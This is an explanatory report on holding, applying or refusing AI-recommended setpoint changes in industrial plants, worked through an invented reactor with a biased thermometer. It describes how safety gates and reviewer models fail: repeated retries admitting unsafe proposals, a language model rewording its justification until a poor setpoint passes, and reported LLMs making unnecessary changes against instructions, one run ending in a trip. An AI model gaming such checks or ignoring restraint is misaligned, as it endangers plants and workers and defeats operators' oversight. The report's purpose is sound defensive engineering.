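# Holding AI-Recommended Setpoint Changes for Human or Simulator Approval

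## How AI recommendations reach a plant, and what it means to hold one

In chemical plants, refineries, power stations and large buildings, automatic controllers try to keep measured quantities, such as reactor temperature, boiler pressure or chilled-water flow, at target values called setpoints. Operators and engineers have traditionally chosen setpoints, in some plants with the help of optimization software, and AI systems now propose them too. In this report, a recommendation is a setpoint change that an AI system has proposed but that has not yet been applied, and the gate is the software rule that applies, holds or refuses each recommendation.

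Holding a recommendation means keeping it from the plant while a person or a simulator checks it. The plant keeps running during the hold, with its controllers still working towards the old setpoint. The layers of control between the AI system and the valves largely determine what a hold can protect against and what its drawbacks are.

### The layers of control, from the valves up

The lowest layer of a plant's control system consists of field devices, which are the sensors and transmitters that measure the process and the valves, pumps and fans that act on it. The next layer is regulatory control, the basic automatic loops that keep measured quantities at their setpoints. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), explains that each loop has a measurement, a controller that compares the measurement with the setpoint, and an actuator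 that carries out the correction. If a reactor runs warmer than its setpoint, the controller opens the cooling valve further. Most loops use the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) algorithm, which responds to the size of the deviation, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. AIChE estimates that there are about 5 billion such loops worldwide.

The controller in these loops acts on the instrument's reading, which is the true value plus any measurement error. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, draws the standard loop this way, with the controller's input equal to the setpoint minus the measured value. The integral part of the algorithm keeps adjusting the valve until that difference is zero, so if the thermometer is wrong, the loop will hold the reactor at the wrong temperature.

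The next layer up, supervisory control, coordinates several quantities at once, mostly by adjusting the setpoints of the loops beneath it. Some plants build this layer from simple fixed elements, which is called advanced regulatory control. Others use model predictive control, in which software uses a model to predict how a whole unit will respond over the coming period and picks the moves that keep the predictions near their targets. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from Skogestad's university, NTNU in Norway, gives the example of an exothermic reactor, one whose reaction releases heat. A composition controller sets the target temperature, and a temperature controller meets that target by changing the flow of coolant.

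Real-time optimization sits above both layers. In Skogestad's formulation, it minimizes the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the product, using a physical model of the process that usually ignores minute-to-minute changes. The supervisory layer then uses the results as its targets.

Each layer has to be slower than the one below it, by a factor of at least 4 and preferably 10 according to Skogestad's rule of thumb. A simple loop completes about 98% of a setpoint change within four time constants (a measure of how quickly the loop responds), so with that spacing the lower layer has practically settled before the upper one moves again.

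The NTNU slides show the operator beside the software in both of the upper layers, and note that real-time optimization is rarely used and manual control is still common. In many plants, then, an operator does the optimizer's job by choosing setpoints and typing them in, so an AI recommendation competes more with that person's judgement than with another program.

The safety instrumented system is separate protective equipment that shuts the process down when a hard limit is reached. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says companies install process control mainly for economic reasons, while protective systems exist to catch excursions beyond safe operating limits. HSE wants the protective system to be sufficiently independent of the control system, and it tells assessors to count a control failure as a way a hazard can start, never as a protection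 against one. A bad setpoint is likewise a way a hazard can start. The trip may well catch its consequences, but a company that relies on the trip to catch bad recommendations will trigger it more often than its designers assumed. In guidance that long predates large language models, HSE classed the use of a learning system for direct process control as novel and asked for a proper assessment of the risks.

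### An invented reactor

This example and its numbers are invented. An exothermic reactor is running at its setpoint of 150 °C. Its operating limit is 158 °C, and it trips at a somewhat higher temperature. An AI system recommends raising the setpoint to 154 °C, because the present feed would convert better at that temperature and earn an extra $400 an hour. The feed will last eight more hours, so the recommendation is worth $3,200 if someone applies it at once.

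Suppose the thermometer reads 5 °C low. The loop brings the reading to the setpoint, so the true temperature ends up 5 °C above it.

| Setpoint and reading | True temperature if the thermometer is right | True temperature if it reads 5 °C low |
|---|---|---|
| 150 °C (current) | 150 °C, 8 °C below the limit | 155 °C, 3 °C below the limit |
| 154 °C (recommended) | 154 °C, 4 °C below the limit | 159 °C, 1 °C above the limit |

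The operator's screen is the same in both of the last two columns. If the thermometer reads more than 4 °C low, following this recommendation will breach the limit.

The AI system recommends a setpoint closer to the limit because operating there is more profitable. Process engineers call the gap between a setpoint and a limit the backoff, and Skogestad notes that backoff from a limit worth reaching costs money in proportion to its size. The proposed cut in backoff from 8 °C to 4 °C would gain $400 an hour, or $100 per degree per hour if the gain is linear. The usual justification is what Skogestad calls the squeeze and shift rule: first reduce the swings in temperature, then move the setpoint closer to the limit. But a constant 5 °C error does not show up in the readings the way swings do. A very steady reactor with a biased thermometer therefore looks like an ideal candidate for a higher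 setpoint, even though raising it removes margin that had been absorbing the error.

### Where the AI system sits, and who applies its changes

AI systems can enter at either of the upper layers. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes how machine learning can support or replace real-time optimization and model predictive control. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let a learned policy choose chiller setpoints at two sites every five minutes. The building management system could change an unsafe command or return to its ordinary rules. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

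More recent work puts language models in the same position. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, placed one above the regulatory loops of a simulated chemical plant. It could change nine setpoints, switch on ready-made control loops or start approved procedures, but it could not operate valves directly. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, set the same limit. The language model proposes actions, an external check approves or rejects them, and the regulatory loops stay unchanged.

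In advisory mode, a person must enter or approve every recommended change. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* describes a demonstration of AspenTech's AI adviser, which works roughly this way. A user asks why a crude oil unit is running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. The software takes a snapshot of the controller, simulates changes to one variable after another, and gives the user a list of options ranked by how close they come to the target. In closed-loop mode, the AI system's changes reach the controllers without individual approval, as they did in Luo and colleagues' buildings.

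Opinions differ on which mode to prefer. The process engineer Umesh Mathur writes in Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants* that advisory optimizers "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits". He gives no figures, but his claim is consistent with the reactor example, where a recommendation that waits for a busy operator loses $400 an hour. However, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, advise operators in joint guidance to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before anyone notices it.

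The two positions conflict only if one mode has to govern every change. A gate can apply a small, well-understood change at once and hold a larger one for approval, so that the same AI system runs in closed-loop mode for some of its recommendations and in advisory mode for others. (Several plants have adopted AI control on such terms.)

### From the thermometer to the setpoint

In the invented reactor, a recommendation begins as a voltage or resistance in a temperature probe. A transmitter turns it into a number, and the control system records 150 °C. Software then averages the readings, discards obvious faults and calculates quantities that no instrument measures directly. A soft sensor is a model that uses continuous measurements to estimate a quantity that is not measured continuously. The reactor might have one that estimates product purity from temperature, pressure and flow, corrected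 by occasional laboratory samples.

Soft sensors save money, but a fault in one instrument affects every estimate that uses it. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) catalogued the 16 calculated quantities of an air-handling plant at their institute in Korea, along with the unverified assumptions behind each. Two assumptions about flow sensors affected six of the 16.

The AI system produces its recommendation from these readings and estimates. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, the language model received a summary of the last four hours of measurements, with alarms and trends, and returned one diagnosis and one action. A first check applied fixed rules to confirm that the setpoint was on the allowed list, the value was within bounds, the step was small enough, and enough time had passed since the last move. A second check, called a shadow rollout, simulated the plant six hours ahead with and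 without the change. An accepted change took effect after a three-minute delay. If a change was rejected, the model could revise its proposal once, and if the revision also failed, the setpoints stayed where they were.

Joo and Kim let language-model agents send commands to real equipment. Every command passed through a single piece of code, which checked the tag (the named point in the control system), the permitted range, whether a person had recently written to the plant, and limits on the size and frequency of changes. The code then wrote the value, read it back and logged the command. In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the controlled quantity into its target band. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one test plant. The setup also goes beyond the use that CISA and ASD's ACSC list as typical, in which language models work on business networks with data exported from the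 plant.

A recommendation is best held just before the new setpoint is written. Until then it is a row in a database, and keeping it there leaves the current setpoint in force. After the write, the regulatory loop starts to move the valve, and the change can only be stopped partway or reversed. This distinction is slightly less sharp when the setpoint is ramped slowly. For longer changes, Vyas and colleagues add a second check that compares the plant's actual path with the predicted one during the move. Operators can also intervene earlier, by excluding a suspect instrument from the calculation. At Joo and Kim's plant, operators leave a dew-point sensor out of their judgements, which works because they know it reads high.

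The 154 °C recommendation would pass every fixed rule described above. The tag is allowed, the value is below 158 °C, the step is 4 °C and nobody has touched the controls. These rules compare the recommendation with other numbers in the system, but none tests whether the reactor is really at 150 °C. Alhazmi's shadow rollout does not test this either, because the simulator started from the exact state of the simulated plant and the scenarios included no sensor faults. Alhazmi intended this as a best case for prediction. A simulator in a real plant has to start from the plant's instrument readings, so it may carry over their errors.

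### What can be wrong with a recommendation

Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, warned in Chemical Processing against following an AI system's advice before finding out why the unit is underperforming. A heat exchanger may be restricting production, an instrument may be starting to plug, or the feed may have changed. These causes look alike from the console, but each corresponds fairly closely to a different fault in a recommendation.

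When the model is in error, the readings are right but the predicted response is wrong. Mathur lists quantities that drift over the years in any plant model, including heat exchanger fouling, reaction speed and pump efficiency. A model that still assumes clean cooling surfaces might recommend 154 °C when the cooling valve is already nearly wide open and the loop cannot hold that temperature. Vyas and colleagues point out that a setpoint can be numerically valid and still out of reach. Such errors tend to show up after the change, when the reading fails to settle at 154 °C or the extra $400 never appears.

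An error in the data is harder to notice than an error in the model, because the feedback that exposes a model error conceals a data error. Data bias is a persistent error in one direction in measurements, estimates or training data, and it is undetected when no check in use reveals it. The NTNU slides point out that integral action takes the process to its setpoints whatever the errors in the control model, but this holds only for the reading. If the thermometer reads 5 °C low, the reading settles at exactly 154 °C while the reactor is at 159 °C, and the product may even improve as predicted. Bias in the training data can do similar damage even when every instrument is now accurate, if the AI system learned from a year in which the thermometer was inaccurate.

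A recommendation that was sound when the AI system calculated it can also be wrong by the time someone applies it. The 154 °C target is for the present feed, so an operator who approves it in the ninth hour sets a temperature for material that has already gone through. Joo and Kim's check for recent human changes guards against one form of this, since a person who has just adjusted the plant may have changed the conditions the recommendation assumed. How quickly a recommendation becomes outdated depends on its layer. Half an hour is a short hold for a target that should last all day, but in Luo and colleagues' buildings, six newer sets of setpoints would have arrived in that time.

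How much a hold helps depends on which of the three faults a recommendation has. Holding a stale recommendation makes it staler, while recalculating it fixes the problem. A simulator can expose a model error unless it contains the same error. A hold helps with data bias only if the check uses evidence that does not depend on the suspect instrument, such as a second thermometer or a heat balance on the coolant.

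### The two costs

A procedure for holding recommendations has to balance two costs. The first is the gain lost by waiting. In the reactor, this is $400 an hour, up to $3,200 when the feed runs out, so a two-hour check that ends in approval loses $800. The company pays this cost on every recommendation it holds, including the good ones.

The other is the harm from a recommendation that looks sound because its data are wrong. At 159 °C that could mean off-grade product, a damaged catalyst, a trip or something worse, depending on how the reactor behaves above its limit and how long it stays there. This harm occurs only when the thermometer is biased and the check misses it, so it is rare and hard to estimate, and it never appears beside the $400 in the daily accounts. Keeping the current setpoint does not eliminate the risk. With the same faulty thermometer the reactor is already at 155 °C,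 and a hold keeps the remaining 3 °C of margin, but nobody learns how small that margin is.

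## Deciding which recommendations to apply, hold or refuse

A gate can sort recommendations by whether more evidence could change its decision. It refuses a recommendation that would be unacceptable whatever a check found, such as a setpoint above the operating limit. If a recommendation may well be sound but there isn't yet enough evidence to decide, the gate holds it and sends it to whoever can supply the missing evidence. It applies the rest.

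### The order of the checks

The gate runs the quickest checks first. The first four in the table compare the recommendation with fixed rules in a fraction of a second, so nobody spends time on a request that could never go through. The other five need some judgement about the plant, and failing any of them puts the recommendation on hold.

| Check | Result of a failure | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
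| 1. Authority and format | Refuse | The AI system, with a reason; a control engineer if it keeps happening |
| 2. Absolute bounds | Refuse | As above |
| 3. Step size and total change | Refuse | The AI system, which may propose a smaller step |
| 4. Time since the last move | Refuse | The AI system, which recalculates when the waiting time ends |
| 5. Consequence and reversibility | Hold | The shift supervisor |
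| 6. Distance to limits | Hold | A simulator, then the operator |
| 7. Novelty | Hold | A process engineer |
| 8. Model uncertainty | Hold | A simulator built on different data, then a process engineer |
| 9. Health of the data | Hold | An instrument technician |

When a recommendation fails several of the last five checks, the technician should get it first, because the other reviewers would be working from the same readings.

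An AI system's authority can depend on circumstances as well as on the tag. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of authority. At the lowest, the AI system may explain and suggest checks but may not issue an instruction to move the plant. At the middle level, it may propose limited changes for a person to approve, and at the highest, it may propose changes within a fixed list of action types and a fixed operating range. Its authority can shrink during an upset or when the data degrade, but the AI system cannot expand it by claiming that a larger change is necessary. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) applies a similar rule to a simulated reactor and distillation column, where the gate refuses all setpoint changes once the plant has tripped.

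Absolute bounds are simple to write but easy to misplace. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) placed a language model above the controllers of a simulated distillation column. In one set of runs, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions arose because the column's operating specification sat on a safety limit, so even good operation triggered the gate. The same gate also corrected 318 harmful proposals, which suggests keeping it and moving the specification and the bound apart. A bound that is too loose causes fewer day-to-day problems but protects less. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that keeping a setpoint within its permitted range does not guarantee that the plant will reach it safely.

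The gate needs a limit on total change as well as on each step. Suppose the invented reactor's gate allows steps of up to 5 °C, spaced at least an hour apart. Two steps of 4 °C could then take the setpoint from 150 °C to the 158 °C operating limit in an hour. Joo and Kim prevent this with hourly and cumulative limits on change. Alhazmi adds a limit of 12 decisions in 48 hours. If a recommendation arrives too soon after the last step, the gate should refuse it instead of queueing it, because it would be out of date by the time it was applied.

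Consequence and reversibility concern what happens if the recommendation is wrong. An operator can quickly set the reactor back to 150 °C, but that will not restore a catalyst that has already overheated. Reversibility should therefore be judged by whether the plant recovers. Vyas and Mercangöz treat opening a blowdown valve, which releases gas from the reactor, as a higher-consequence action, and their gate requires supporting pressure readings and a recovery plan.

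The designer has to choose a threshold for distance to limits. The reactor's gate might hold any change that uses up half or more of the remaining distance. It would then hold an increase to 154 °C, which uses 4 of the remaining 8 °C, but pass an increase to 151 °C. How high to set such thresholds depends on the consequences of waiting.

### The ADMIT checks on evidence and procedure

The fixed rules check a tag, a number and the time. The ADMIT framework (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) also checks the justification for the number. Misra and colleagues designed it to evaluate industrial language models, and Vyas and Mercangöz turned it into a working gate. The AI system must submit an action record with each proposal, containing the change, the diagnosis behind it, the evidence with its sources, the checks already done, the confidence and a way to reverse the change. The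 gate then runs four deterministic checks.

| Check | What it verifies | What the 154 °C record needs |
|---|---|---|
| T0, record integrity | The record is complete and its references exist | The controller's tag, the new value and valid evidence identifiers |
| T1, evidence | The cited evidence is available, current and of the right kind | The temperature reading and an analysis of the present feed |
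| T2, hazard | The record identifies the hazard that matters, or passes the decision upward | Overheating beyond 158 °C |
| T3, operational admissibility | Authority, operating mode, procedure, confidence and reversibility all fit the action | A loop in automatic, a verified measurement and a way back to 150 °C |

In Vyas and Mercangöz's version, software collects the evidence in a log of measurements, alarms, pump states and trends that nobody can change undetected. The language model's diagnosis does not count as evidence, and any claim in it, such as that the new feed is richer, must cite supporting evidence from the log.

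Each check is a hard gate, so a strong result elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. Misra and colleagues calculate an overall score only for records that have passed every hard gate, with weights of 15% for evidence, 15% for hazard, 20% for admissibility, 30% for simulated consequences and 20% for usefulness. A weighted average alone would give a fairly high score of 0.85 to a record with no valid evidence and full marks for everything else.

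T0 to T3 are good at catching proposals that break a written rule. In a small offline test, they blocked 12 of 20 proposals that Vyas and Mercangöz had deliberately made inadmissible, including attempts to bypass protective equipment. The four steps do not predict how the plant will respond, so an action can pass them all and still cause harm. A further step, T4, simulates the action. The rules come from a plant profile that engineers write by hand, and a missing procedure or wrong limit in that profile leads to the same wrong verdicts every time.

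They are also weak against data bias. Suppose the reactor's thermometer reads 5 °C low. The log contains a reading of 150 °C with the right tag and a fresh timestamp, so T1 passes. T3 requires a verified measurement, which could catch the error if verifying means comparing the thermometer with a second instrument, but not if it only means confirming that the transmitter shows no fault.

### Review by a second language model

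Another option is to have a second language model review the proposal. In Vyas and Mercangöz's version, the reviewer receives the proposed commands, the state of the plant, the diagnosis and the command limits. It uses written criteria to check whether the action addresses the suspected fault, moves the plant in the right direction, stays away from protective limits and is in proportion to the problem. It returns a verdict with a confidence level, reasons and any risks identified. Such a reviewer can take account of information that no rule covers, such as an operator's note that the next feed tank is nearly empty.

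A second model that reviews recommendations may make the same mistakes as the model that produced them. Vyas and Mercangöz used the same underlying model for both jobs and acknowledge this risk, and in some of their trials the review led to more plant stops than no review. Choosing a different model only partly reduces this risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are individually more accurate. A second model's review may therefore become less independent as models improve.

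Adding more reviewers runs into the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on about 1,000 text-classification items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between two judges' errors. By a standard formula, k judges with an average error correlation of r are worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, so these nine were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The exact figures will not carry over from text classification to reactors, but a panel reading one set of plant data has an extra reason to make the same mistake.

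Misra and colleagues don't let language models decide the outcome of their hard gates. A plant can still use a language model to review recommendations. If the model flags a problem, the gate holds a recommendation that it would otherwise have applied. The model's approval has no effect, and the recommendation must still pass every other check.

### Scores for novelty and model uncertainty

Checks 7 and 8 in the first table need numbers. DeepMind (2018) described an early industrial example, an AI system for cooling Google's data centres. The system estimated its confidence in every possible action, dropped the low-confidence ones, and then checked the rest against the operators' constraints.

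A deep ensemble is one way to obtain such an estimate. Engineers train several copies of the same model, each from a different random starting point and with the data in a different order. They use the average of the copies' predictions as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. For example, if five models predict that the highest reading after a move to 154 °C will be 154.6, 154.7, 154.9, 155.1 and 155.2 °C, the mean is 154.9 °C and the standard deviation is about 0.25 °C.

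Close agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right for the reactor, because copies that settle on nearly the same solution have a narrow spread even if their shared prediction is wrong (*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, 2026). Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested ensembles among 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The ensembles' spread was larger where their error was larger, but it was too small to match the actual error. An ensemble is therefore useful for picking out the least certain recommendations to hold, as long as nobody treats the 0.25 °C as a realistic error.

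Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee. In its split form, engineers set aside past cases not used in training and record how far off the model was in each. With 199 such cases, the 190th smallest error gives a 95% interval. If that error is 1.6 °C, the interval for the highest reading runs from 153.3 to 156.5 °C, entirely below the 158 °C limit.

The same approach also scores novelty. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual a new case is compared with past ones. If 3 of the 199 past cases were at least as unusual as this one, the p-value is (3 + 1) ÷ (199 + 1), or 0.02. A gate might hold any case with a p-value below 0.05.

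The method guarantees that a new outcome will fall inside its interval with at least 95% probability, whatever the model, if the new case and the set-aside cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. For a plant, this roughly means that the process is stable. The 95% is an average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for a rare feed and higher for common ones.

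Plants do not stay stable for long. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows that the intervals lose little coverage merely because successive readings are similar. A changing process is a more serious problem, and the theory offers limited protection against it. Lawal and colleagues found that on cases like those in training, their 95% conformal intervals contained at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. When they tested conditions outside the training data, such as a power plant in hotter weather than its model had seen, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% across the 11 methods that always return an interval.

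The intervals may not widen to warn of this. *SteelAgent* (2026) tested 90% intervals for the strength of steel. When the data came from a source the model had not seen, only 37.6% of outcomes fell inside the intervals, yet their average width stayed within a fairly narrow range across all the tests. One mechanism, which Lawal and colleagues identified, is that intervals from tree-based models stop changing at the edge of the training data. If the reactor had never run above 152 °C in training, such a model would give much the same interval at 154 °C as at 152 °C.

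A variant called weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions. When there are too few such cases, it returns no finite interval, which is a reason for the gate to hold the recommendation. In Lawal and colleagues' hardest tests, the method returned no finite interval for 85% of cases on average. But it cannot detect a change in how the plant responds to familiar inputs. A reactor with fouled cooling surfaces can have the same temperatures and feed as last year but respond differently to a new setpoint.

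Engineers can check the intervals against what happens after each change. If 95% intervals work as intended, four or more of 20 independent outcomes should fall outside them less than 2% of the time. That many misses therefore justifies holding similar recommendations until someone finds the cause. *SteelAgent* proposes such a rolling count, though the count alone does not identify what has changed.

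None of these scores will reveal an error in the reactor's thermometer. The errors in the set-aside cases are differences between predicted and actual readings, so the interval from 153.3 to 156.5 °C is for the next reading, not the true temperature. If the thermometer reads 5 °C low, the true temperature range is 158.3 to 161.5 °C, entirely above the limit.

### How retries weaken a gate

A language model can answer a refusal with a new proposal in seconds, and Vyas and Mercangöz allow up to four proposals per decision. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that such retries make an imperfect check more likely to admit an unsafe proposal. Suppose a check wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals, and an AI system keeps submitting unsafe proposals until one passes. The check stops all of k independent tries with probability 0.95^k,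 so it admits at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^k.

| Tries | Probability that an unsafe proposal gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.92 |

The gate can fail even if the AI system isn't trying to defeat it. In Wan and colleagues' example, each proposal gets its own noisy test, and with enough proposals, one test is bound to be wrong by enough to let a bad proposal through.

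The calculation holds only if errors on different tries are independent. If every try has exactly the same error, the probability of admitting an unsafe proposal stays at 5% however many tries are allowed. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the probability could be as high as k times 5% for k tries, or 50% for ten. A designer who allows four tries can keep the total within 5%, however the errors are related, by using a check that wrongly admits at most 1.25% of unsafe proposals on each try.

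Deterministic checks such as T0 to T3 give the same result for the same record, so resubmitting a bad record unchanged will not get it through, but rewording it might. Vyas and Mercangöz's gate returns violation codes with suggested remedies, and the AI system may correct the record without changing the commands. This is reasonable when the fault was a mistyped reference, but it also lets a language model revise its justification until the record for a poor setpoint passes the checks.

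### Certifying a set of setpoints

Wan and colleagues' remedy is a gate that first works out a set of actions it can certify as safe, and then applies a proposal only if it belongs to that set. Otherwise, the plant switches to a fallback that engineers have separately established as safe.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the probability of the certified set containing any unsafe action equals the highest probability with which any AI system, however badly it behaves, could get an unsafe proposal applied. If every action in the set is safe, the system cannot choose an unsafe one, and if the set does contain an unsafe action, a bad enough system will choose it. The result holds however many proposals the system tries, and the plant's owner can replace the AI system without redoing the safety argument. Testing proposals one at a time controls the wrong probability, because each test may be 95% reliable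 while the set of all actions that would pass almost certainly contains an unsafe one.

The second part of the theorem covers a series of decisions. The probability that the plant breaks its limits is at most the sum of the risks of a faulty set at each decision, plus the risk that the design-time safety case is wrong. Luo and colleagues' chillers received new setpoints every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so a risk of 0.1% per decision would give a bound of about 29% for a single day. Wan and colleagues therefore also offer a version in which one estimate of the plant's state must hold, with a single risk, for the whole period.

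The theorem assumes that the AI system has no other route to the controllers and that nothing it supplies can enlarge the set. Its suggestions may narrow the set without harm. A rule that waives certification when the AI system reports high confidence would break the guarantee, because a faulty system could report high confidence every time. The same reasoning supports letting a language-model reviewer add holds but never remove them.

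For the reactor, suppose that calibration records rule out a thermometer error of more than 5 °C, and that the temperature swings by up to 1 °C around its setpoint. The highest setpoint that is safe under every remaining possibility is 158 − 5 − 1 = 152 °C. The gate can apply anything from the current 150 °C up to 152 °C, but it will not apply 154 °C however many times the AI system proposes it. If a second thermometer narrowed the possible error to 3 °C, the highest safe setpoint would rise to 154 °C, adding $200 an hour. If the error could be 8 °C, the gate could no longer certify even the current setpoint as safe.

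This arithmetic is deterministic, so all the statistical risk lies in the estimate of the thermometer's error. Wan and colleagues recommend this arrangement because it lets engineers concentrate on one number. If the recorded maximum error were 2 °C but the true error were 5 °C, the gate would certify 154 °C and the reactor would exceed its limit. Their second theorem concerns plant states that the data cannot tell apart, and bears on how to find such errors. The estimate also needs care when there are many instruments, because 13 independent 95% ranges are all correct only 51% of the time.

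Wan and colleagues do not specify how to determine which actions are safe. Checking a change to one setpoint takes only a subtraction, but checking a plan that changes three setpoints on connected units could require a lot of simulation, or bounds so cautious that they exclude most of the profitable settings.

### Four recommendations for the reactor

The following examples use the 5 °C error range and the 1 °C swing, so that the certified set ends at 152 °C.

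| Recommendation | Circumstances | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise to 151 °C | Present feed, steady reading | Apply |
| Raise to 154 °C | Present feed, steady reading | Hold, for the instrument technician |
| Raise to 160 °C | A feed that reacts more slowly | Refuse |
| Lower to 146 °C | Cooling water has warmed briefly, and the reading is 152 °C and falling | Refuse, and keep the current setpoint |

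There is no reason to delay the first recommendation, because it earns about $100 an hour and the true temperature cannot exceed 157 °C even with the worst error and swing. If the AI system then keeps requesting one more degree, the gate will stop the increases at 152 °C.

The gate holds the 154 °C recommendation because new evidence could make it acceptable. If the technician shows that the thermometer is accurate to within 3 °C, the gate can apply the change. In the meantime, the AI system could propose 152 °C, which would earn about half of the extra $400 an hour without waiting for anyone.

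A setpoint of 160 °C exceeds the operating limit, so no measurement could justify it. The AI system gets a reason code and may try again within its allowance. If such proposals recur, a control engineer should investigate, because the AI system may be using the wrong limit.

The right response to the last recommendation is to do nothing, because the temperature loop has already opened the cooling valve and the reading is coming back on its own. The change looks cautious, and a gate that checked only the distance to the upper limit would apply it. However, a setpoint of 146 °C would cost perhaps $400 an hour in lost conversion, and in some exothermic reactors a cooler setpoint lets unreacted feed build up and release its heat later. Language models seem prone to making unnecessary changes. In Alhazmi's simulated plant, they made changes in 40 of 60 episodes that the basic loops would have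 handled unaided, despite instructions to show restraint. One of those episodes ended in a trip after five changes that had each passed the checks.

Alhazmi proposes an enforced rule that blocks a change whenever the plant is predicted to stay within its safety limits and targets without it. If the rule applied to every change, it would also block the 154 °C recommendation, because the reactor is running acceptably at 150 °C. The rule should therefore cover only changes meant to correct an upset, not those meant to earn more money, and the action record has to show which kind each change is. The AI system also needs a way to recommend no change. Vyas and Mercangöz include "no action" among the permitted commands, and Misra and colleagues accept "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid answers when the evidence is poor. Restraint also takes up operators' time. In a small pilot by Alhazmi,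 a conservative version of the rule cut the share of operation that the AI system managed without handing over to an operator from 100% to about 41%.

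## Finding biased data before relying on it

The gate holds the 154 °C recommendation for an instrument technician to review, because the new setpoint is safe only if the thermometer is accurate to within 3 °C. The technician needs evidence from a source other than the thermometer to check its accuracy. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) argues that correcting any measurement requires such independent evidence.

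### How bias gets into the data

The most familiar source of biased data is sensor drift. *A Multi-Gradient-Descent-Integrated Physics-Informed Autoencoder for Sensor Fault Detection in Data Center Chillers* lists extreme temperatures, humidity, dust and vibration among the causes of sensor faults in cooling systems. Drift is hard to notice because it is slow. A thermometer that loses 0.1 °C a week takes almost a year to read 5 °C low, and no single day's readings look odd.

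Late laboratory results cause a different error. If a result takes six hours to arrive, the reactor's purity soft sensor runs uncorrected for most of an eight-hour feed, and the correction may then carry over to a feed it doesn't fit.

A soft sensor can also be wrong when every instrument is accurate, because the feed or the equipment has changed. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, tested seven types of model on data from a 50-metre tank in Nanjing that settles solids out of mine waste. The models were trained only on normal runs and estimated the concentration of the thickened slurry from flow and pressure. On a new normal run, their average errors were between 0.02 and 0.4 in the study's scaled units. After changes that barely showed in the inputs, such as a shift in slurry properties or a failure in chemical dosing, the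 errors rose to between 22.8 and 24.4. All seven models did about equally badly, which suggests that the inputs lacked the necessary information and that a better model would not have helped. Instrument faults, such as a biased pressure sensor, caused smaller average errors, from 0.05 to 5.3 depending on the model.

Zong and colleagues then added a correction based on late measurements, process signals and a language model's reading of the plant's logs. It cut the errors from hidden changes by only about 20%, partly because the method limits its corrections when the evidence is weak. For one model, removing those safeguards cut the error from hidden changes from 18.3 to 5.3, but raised the error by a third when the change was visible in the inputs.

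Training records are also limited to what past operators chose to do. Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* that industrial records may have few or no examples of faulty or degraded equipment. The reasons for operators' choices can also mislead a model. Suppose the reactor's operators raised the temperature only when the feed was unusually rich. The records would show high conversion at high temperatures, and a model could attribute the feed's effect to the temperature. The plant would then gain less than the predicted $400 an hour.

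Zong and colleagues' second test shows how much such gaps can matter. They trained the same seven types of model on 29 simulated penicillin batches that followed a standard recipe. Five of the seven had larger errors on batches controlled by operators than on a new batch that followed the recipe, and one had almost three times the error.

Engineers usually test a model on records they have set aside, but this test misses any bias that those records share with the training data. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, selected chest X-rays so that every image of an enlarged heart came from one type of view and every normal image came from another. Their model scored 97.9% on validation images with the same pattern, but accuracy fell to about 40% when they swapped the views. The equivalent test for the reactor would be a small planned temperature rise on ordinary feed. The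 gate already permits such rises up to 152 °C. Zhang and colleagues also found that data aimed at a specific suspected error corrected it better than the same amount of general data, although someone has to suspect the error first.

### How a feedback loop hides a sensor fault

When the temperature sensor reads 5 °C low, the control loop brings the reading back to its setpoint, so the reactor runs at 155 °C while the screen shows 150 °C. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same effect in equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen.

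A sudden fault leaves a brief trace that an operator might notice on the trend display. The reading drops to 145 °C, the controller partly closes the cooling valve, and the reactor warms until the reading is back at 150 °C. With slow drift, the controller makes the same correction in steps too small to see.

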